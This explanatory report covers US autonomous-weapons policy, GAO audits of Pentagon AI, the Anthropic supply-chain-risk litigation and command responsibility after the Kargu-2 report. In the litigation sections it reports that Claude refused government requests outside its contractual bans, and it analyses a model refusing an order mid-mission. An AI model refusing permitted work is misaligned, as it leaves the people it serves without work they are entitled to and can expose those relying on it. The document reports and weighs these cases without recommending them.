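The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June also known as NSPM-11, directs the Secretary of War to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. He must also have it reviewed every year because AI is changing so quickly. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes terms for companies that supply AI to the armed forces.

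The memorandum doesn't specify which paragraphs of the directive to change. It doesn't mention the senior reviews, the exemptions or the phrase about appropriate human judgment, so the Pentagon could keep all of them. The introduction blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and one part of the general policy directs agencies to speed up the adoption of AI and eliminate unnecessary barriers. Officials who see two rounds of senior approval as such a barrier could cite this instruction to shorten them.

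The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, it would have to require something close to a human on the loop, which the 2023 directive does not. But the definition can be read more loosely, because "as needed" may allow corrections after a mission. Commanders at every level remain accountable for the memorandum's obligations on civil liberties and surveillance.

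It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), published in late October, does not mention a new edition, but this is only weak evidence that none exists because the article is about a different set of AI guidelines. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 edition for public release, but it changed its targeting doctrine this April without an announcement and might have revised the directive the same way. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

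A useful update would probably address at least three gaps. Just Security recommends a tighter definition of a target group and rules for AI that plans an attack before anyone fires a weapon. The directive applies to one weapon at a time, but AI may soon connect many weapons, sensors and planning programs, and the most important choice may come from software that is not a weapon. The Pentagon could also restore the 2012 rule on lost communications, which would take little effort and save engineers from having to infer it.

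### What the auditors found

The quality of the reviews depends on people who can test AI and explain its limits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a report on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

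The projects included weapons as well as tools for surveillance and tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

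The four cases may be worse than KJZZ's wording suggests. That wording would fit projects in which some requirements matched the tenets, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none did. Identified risks, on the other hand, can be a good sign, because a team that has looked for risks and found some may be safer than one that has found none, if it acts on them.

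Ten projects are also a small sample, less than 3% of the 378, and GAO chose them rather than drawing them at random. Some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey therefore does not show that 40% of all Pentagon AI projects have unsuitable requirements, but it does show that a project can be partly developed before anyone has decided who will monitor the system later.

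Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and aren't formal instructions. But Directive 3000.09 does require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the officials who approve it must verify that it meets this requirement and that a monitoring regime is in place.

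By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts (45%), Military Times reports. In February the division responsible for the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The working council where different parts of the department discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had difficulties that they thought closer cooperation could have eased.

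GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Eight days is too short to draw conclusions from, but officials had also told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which is more worrying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

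The reorganisation also affects the independence of weapons approval. In August 2025, according to GAO, the Pentagon made its chief AI office, which contains the responsible-AI division, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development, so the same person supervises the office that is supposed to speed up AI and helps decide whether a particular AI weapon is fit to go ahead. The conflict of interest is limited because the other two officials must also agree. The arrangement is still awkward, much as it would be if a robot company's chief engineer controlled the head of safety's job.

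### What the new command would decide

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in the US forces in peacetime. The command would build autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the twelfth combatant command. In early summer Hegseth had ordered a new post for a manager of uncrewed systems who would report directly to the leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). It is not clear how the manager's work would fit with the command's.

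A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. The team is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Its chief executive, Owen West, reports directly to Hegseth. West is a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. A one-page memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to choose a commander and until 1 October 2027 to bring the command to its first level of readiness, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

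Congress has to authorise a new combatant command by law. The team was due to talk to Congress by the end of December about the command's purchasing powers and other powers like those of a military service. If Congress doesn't pass a law in time, the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. That could get the work started, but a later secretary could take those powers back just as easily.

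The command's approved mission is to work with industry and the rest of the military to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. It would probably decide which drones to buy, how fast to adapt them and how to train their operators. Neither the mission statement nor the timetable that Vincent describes gives it the power to approve autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, that power stays with the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman. The commander responsible for a region would presumably still decide on the use of the weapons in a war there.

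The US Special Operations Command is a rough model for the new command. It is a combatant command that also has some of the powers of a military service, and the directive gives it the same duties as the Army, Navy and Air Force. It has to test its weapons, have lawyers review them, certify that operators are properly trained and submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. The update to the directive could assign these duties to the new command by name. Otherwise, the directive's general rules would still apply to the new command, but people could argue about which office had to submit a drone for approval if the command developed it and the Army intended to use it.

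Pressure for speed would strain this division of labour, because an organisation that exists to field drones in large numbers will want short reviews, and its commander will have four stars and the secretary's support. But the command could also help with safety if it collected reports of failures from every service. A warning about false missile tracks never reached the Patriot crews in Kuwait, and a single headquarters for uncrewed systems would be well placed to pass on such warnings if someone there had the job of doing it.

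### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It considers the directive inadequate because "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum. An official could call almost any level of judgment appropriate, even if the person responsible decides hours before the attack and never sees the target. The organisation also doubts that a machine can make the judgments the law of war requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. It objects in principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person, even if the machine is accurate.

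Defenders of the directive reply that one fixed level of control would suit some weapons and make others ineffective. A defence against a missile that arrives in seconds leaves people far less time to decide than a drone that circles over a village for an hour. Just Security also notes that "meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners prefer, is equally ambiguous. Supporters can also point to the testing and the two senior reviews, which are real obstacles to a reckless programme. People with rifles misidentify targets too, so a human decision at the last moment doesn't guarantee a better result.

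A general rule for all weapons has to be flexible, as the defenders say, but that makes it more important to know how officials apply it. The directive does not require them to publish their approvals, their refusals or their reasons. If they did so for even a few weapons, with the secret parts removed, outsiders could see what "appropriate" means in practice. No evidence about accuracy could answer the objection in principle, because someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will reject the autonomous guard robot even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

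Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty instead of a national policy. The United Nations aimed to conclude one by 2026, but governments have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade and, according to Just Security, still disagree about how to define them. A treaty also wouldn't bind countries that refused to join. The White House memorandum says that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and defenders of US policy can argue that a ban would restrict the more careful side. That argument is stronger against a total ban than against a rule that a commander must be able to call a weapon off.

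The criticism that the directive is only a policy is harder to answer. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the 2023 edition, and a successor can replace the directive without a vote in Congress. It also applies only to the Department of Defense, so it would not bind the CIA if the CIA used its own autonomous weapon.

Some senators want to put similar rules into law. A June 2026 bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require personnel to exercise appropriate human judgment and to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. The monitoring duty would go further than the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve weapons that nobody supervises. Senate bill S. 4697, as published by the U.S. Congress, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over such a weapon. It is unclear how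 far either text has advanced.

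## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a supplier limit what the military does?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to hold it to limits it could not change alone. Anthropic supplies the armed forces with Claude, a language model that reads and writes text and can operate other software. The company's terms banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop the bans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* describes as traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. A judge in California struck down the designation in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

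An armed drone or robot could use a model like Claude to choose its targets. Companies that build such machines also have to ask whether they can sell one to an army and still restrict its use.

### A contract and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July the Pentagon's chief AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always contained the two bans, which were already in force when the Pentagon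 gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

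On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as a danger and its product as indispensable.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would go on using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract,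 writing, "I think we are very close here."

Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who review autonomous weapons. He also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation.

### What "lawful" leaves open

A promise to use Claude only lawfully would have ruled out much less than Anthropic wanted. US policy permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and using them might still be lawful if the Pentagon dropped those reviews.

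Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about reliability, so it could change as the models improve. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in these weapons.

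Anthropic opposes mass domestic surveillance for a different reason, which is that it violates fundamental rights. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would do little to prevent them.

A supplier is well placed to judge how reliable its model is, because it has seen the model fail in ways a customer may not have seen yet. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to give in, since it estimated that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

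But reliability depends on the task and on the rest of the weapon. A model that cannot tell a fighter from a civilian may still recognise a warship in an empty stretch of sea, and a ban on all lethal autonomous warfare rules out both uses. The Pentagon can also answer that its own tests are meant to establish whether a weapon is reliable enough, though that is less reassuring because its responsible-AI division is so short of staff.

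### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) asks the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the notice issued under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. In California, the company challenged the notice issued under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

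| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

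Under section 3252, the danger must come from an adversary who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts and hacking, which are unlike an open argument over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step, because his letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

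Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Trump appointed both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company had "noble intentions".

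Different wording largely explains the different results. The majority did not dispute that section 3252 requires bad intent or that Anthropic had none, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*.

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential. Part of the disagreement may come from what each court had to judge. Lin also had before her the posts in which Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". But she relied on Michael's memo as well, which is hard to read as being only about a contract term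 because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

MeriTalk reports that in practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies, and to military contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises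 no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

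### Would a restricted model fail when needed?

Air defence illustrates the majority's practical concern. Suppose a battery relies on a language model to sort radar tracks, and during an attack the model's restrictions block the request as autonomous killing. The soldiers would then have seconds to sort the tracks themselves. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority added that failing to adopt or use a technology carries risks, as does using it too early, and that the President and the defence secretary have to balance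 them.

The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation, which media reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin's order notes that nobody recorded what the executive's concern was, that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. Both courts may have the facts right, since a commander can lose confidence in a supplier over a question the supplier thought harmless.

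Henderson answered that Anthropic stated its limits openly. A saboteur depends on secrecy, whereas a buyer who knows about a restriction can negotiate, plan around it or choose another product. She argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The wording of section 4713 partly supports her, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

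Taken literally, the majority's definition of "manipulate" also covers ordinary safety engineering. A drone maker that builds in a geofence deliberately controls how the drone operates, and so does a robot maker that limits an arm's speed. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security, but after this ruling a company's good intentions would not protect it.

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative site that supports the Pentagon's case, lists requests that Claude refused about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. None of these obviously involves autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, the two uses banned in the contract. Claude was less predictable than its published limits suggested, as the Pentagon feared, but dropping the two bans would not have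 solved that. At least one such problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Tests should catch a refusal that happens every time, but they can miss a rare one. If a model refuses 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, testers who try 300 have a 74% chance of seeing no refusals. They need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same odds apply to a model that picks a wrong target once in 1,000 attempts, the kind of failure that worries Anthropic.

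Rare failures are a problem with every language model. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that this opacity is not unique to Claude. A supplier that accepts every lawful use can still deliver a model that refuses at the wrong moment. The majority's argument is therefore strongest where a supplier deliberately trains a restriction into the model and there is no time for a second attempt with the weapon. It is much weaker for a model that summarises reports, because an analyst can do the work by hand if the model refuses.

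### Three ways to limit use

Suppose a company supplies the target-selection software for a group of drones and forbids autonomous attacks. Jamming is about to cut the operators' radio link, and a commander wants to let the drones choose their own targets for 20 minutes.

If the limit exists only in the contract, the drones take off and attack as ordered. The department may have broken its agreement, but the company can complain, sue or refuse to renew only afterwards. A contract term limits command authority only if the department turns it into an order to its commanders. Lin found that the two bans in Claude Gov existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

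A contract can intrude further if it requires the military to ask permission during an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He described this as an "approval role" in the chain of command, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei says the limits concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say beyond the usage limits. If Michael's account is right, requiring a call was a poor arrangement, because a commander with 20 minutes before the link fails cannot wait for a company's lawyers, and the company would know too little about the battle to answer well. The two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance.

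If the company has trained the software to refuse, the commander's order has no effect, and nobody in the chain of command can reverse the refusal in time. This is the only one of the three methods that works even when the user ignores the contract, so it could also block an unlawful order or stop a thief from using stolen drones. It resembles a protective stop on a factory robot, which usually makes the robot safe, but a defensive weapon that stops may leave the people behind it exposed. The software can also misjudge a request because it knows little about the circumstances.

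Designers can reduce the damage by having the software check the mission plan before take-off. If it rejects the autonomous phase then, the commander still has time to use other weapons. If the software refuses in the air, it should at least hand the choice of target back to an operator, though in this example jamming would prevent that too.

The third method is to withdraw the service, and its effect depends on where the software runs. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. For such a model, withdrawal means supplying no new versions. The commander keeps the drones that are ready today,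 and the armed forces have months to find another supplier. Amodei offered several times to help with that changeover.

The Pentagon's strongest complaint thus concerns trained refusals, while the two bans in Claude Gov were contract terms. The majority connected them by arguing that Anthropic could train a future model to enforce its contract. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install any future model. That leaves the department with a reason to test new models carefully and perhaps to buy elsewhere. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Such control does create uncertainty, but contract terms that leave a deployed model working create less of it than a remote off switch would.

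### What the government now asks of suppliers

The White House memorandum of June 2026 that ordered a new edition of the weapons directive also sets terms for suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

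The memorandum does not mention usage policies. The clause clearly covers a remote off switch and probably covers a trained refusal. A written ban with no technical enforcement is harder to classify, because it gives the company a legal claim but no power to stop the machine. It is also unclear whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies to the whole list, an agency could still accept a restriction that the supplier had disclosed. An official could use that reading to keep a supplier, or the stricter one to end its contract.

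The clause could also affect the safety of drones and robots. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault may want to ground every machine at once, as Cruise did with its cars. Under the memorandum, it would need the government's approval first. That is sensible in wartime, when grounding a fleet could get people killed, but it is then important to have an official who can give approval at any hour.

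Other AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms more readily. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. His memo is weak evidence about what the layer does, because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the customer. He has a point if the layer cannot block requests, but if it can, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI a technical restriction of the kind it says it fears from Anthropic.

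Hegseth's order of 9 January requires the "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, which leaves little room for a company to negotiate its own exceptions. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, rivals that also supply the Pentagon. The employees signed in a personal capacity.

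### The robot makers' pledge

Robot makers had set a similar limit in 2022, when Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots with advanced mobility, or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to explore technical features that would make weaponisation harder. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves, and the pledge did not bind other companies.

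The pledge is broader than Anthropic's ban in that it also covers guns that a person aims and fires by remote control. But it has no outside inspector and no penalty for breaking it. A signatory can write the promise into its terms of sale and refuse repairs or software updates to a customer who violates them, but it may never learn someone has bolted a rifle onto a robot it sold years ago. Footage of a Chinese military exercise in 2024 showed a rifle on a four-legged robot that resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to the army. The denial could be true even if the robot was Unitree's, since an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer. It is unclear whether all the signatories still keep to the pledge in 2026.

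Technical features would make the promise more effective. For example, a robot could be designed to stop walking if its sensors detected the recoil of a gun. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, a company that sold such a robot to the Pentagon would be deliberately controlling how the robot works, and the Pentagon could treat that control as a supply-chain risk if it threatened a military task. A signatory that only put the promise in its terms of sale would give the Pentagon less to object to, but would also have less power to stop anyone from arming the robot.

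## Who answers for an autonomous attack: the Kargu-2 report and the law of command responsibility

A supplier's restrictions and the Pentagon's reviews apply before a weapon attacks. Once an autonomous weapon has killed the wrong people, prosecutors and the victims' families have to turn to the law of war. That law offers several ways to hold a person or a state to account, but lawyers disagree about whether they are enough, and no known court case has tested their arguments. Two drones reportedly chose their own targets in war, the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya and the Russian V2U in Ukraine, but both are too poorly documented to serve as test cases.

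### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

In 2020 forces loyal to Libya's internationally recognised government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish help and drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops. A report by the United Nations (2021) panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya states that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers and "remotely engaged" them. It adds that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

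The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives at it and explodes. A person can also fly it by hand, according to KPBS (2021).

The two sentences attracted little notice until the press found them two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought such an attack would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". But the panel gave no date, place or number of victims for any Kargu-2 attack. Axios said it was unclear whether any soldiers died, and a legal analysis from West Point, the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), read the passage as describing only a possible use. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary drone made any particular attack. Even a weapon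 that can attack without a data link may have had one at the time, or a person may have picked its target before the link was cut.

In the panel's report, the phrase "suffered significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system that the drones were destroying. A press article reproduced in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seems to settle the matter because it applies the phrase to Haftar's forces and attributes the casualties to the drones' harassment.

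The panel's evidence is hard to judge because a single footnote covers the whole passage on the fighting. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without indicating which of them supports the claim about autonomy. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. A table records that the panel identified the weapon in Libya on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for its transfer. The panel's main job was to identify weapons that had entered Libya in breach of the embargo. A photograph of wreckage can be enough to establish a weapon's presence, but it does not show who chose the target.

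The panel investigated other attacks far more thoroughly. For an air strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020, it gave the time, the place and a death toll of 30 students, and attached a Libyan technical report that identified the missile from its fragments. It considered whether the students were taking part in the fighting and concluded that the strike had almost certainly violated the law of war, a conclusion it did not reach about the Kargu-2.

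Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the drone could strike autonomously. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. STM has an interest in saying this, and how a manufacturer intends a weapon to be used does not prove how soldiers used it. On balance, the Kargu-2 report is decent evidence that the drones were in Libya, weak evidence that they attacked without a link to an operator, and no evidence that one killed a person it had selected itself.

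Even a confirmed killing might have been lawful. Soldiers who retreat remain legitimate targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A crime would be more likely if a drone had attacked a civilian driver or a soldier with his hands up, either of whom image-recognition software might well misclassify as a fighter.

The claims about the V2U drone have a similar weakness. Just Security says that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. This description comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine can examine V2Us that crash on its territory, but it has reason to stress how dangerous its enemy's weapons are. Investigators may find a camera, a processor and perhaps some software in a recovered drone, but they would need data from a particular mission to establish that it chose a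 target by itself. Just Security cites no attack in which a V2U did so.

### What command responsibility requires

The doctrine of command responsibility rests mainly on two treaties. One is Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their soldiers know the rules, prevent and suppress breaches, report them, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

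Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), turns these duties into a ground for conviction. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces concerned;
- those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or were about to;
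- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The test of knowledge is stricter for civilian superiors, such as ministers. They can be held responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

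The United States and Türkiye have joined neither treaty, though military manuals and customary law contain versions of the same doctrine. Protocol I also may not have covered the Libyan fighting, because it applies to wars between states and the Lieber Institute describes the fighting as apparently an internal conflict. The ICC could still have taken up a case, because the Security Council referred Libya to it in 2011.

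A machine fails the second test on the list because war crimes require a state of mind, usually intent, and a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no intent. Without a crime, there is nothing the commander should have known about or punished. The remedies do not fit either, because a commander can ground a drone or have its software repaired but cannot court-martial it.

The ICC tries only natural persons, and its judges must construe crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy. These rules make it hard to treat a drone as part of a commander's "forces", even though a commander can have more control over a machine than over a frightened young soldier. Command responsibility still covers the commander's human subordinates. If an operator deliberately sends a drone into a crowded market and the commander finds out and does nothing, the commander can still be held responsible,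 even if the drone steered itself for the last kilometre.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against such weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. His example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered, through its own decision rather than a malfunction.

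Sparrow then considers who could take the blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted everything it would do. The commander could accept the risk, as artillery officers do for shells that drift off course, but Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compares the machine to a child soldier, whom adults cannot fully control but who is too young to bear the blame.

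*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that a robot cannot form criminal intent and that its operator or commander would normally escape conviction unless they meant it to commit a crime. Victims who sued for damages would face the immunity that American law gives the armed forces and, often, their contractors, as well as the cost of suing from another continent.

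*Out of the Loop*, a 2013 article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, had already disputed such conclusions, pointing out that a person still decides how to program the weapon and where to launch it. Someone who sends a drone into a town when it cannot tell soldiers from civilians commits the crime personally, so no doctrine about subordinates is needed. Defenders of existing law can add that honest mistakes go unpunished with every weapon. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a shovel for a rifle has usually committed no crime, and few people call that a gap in responsibility.

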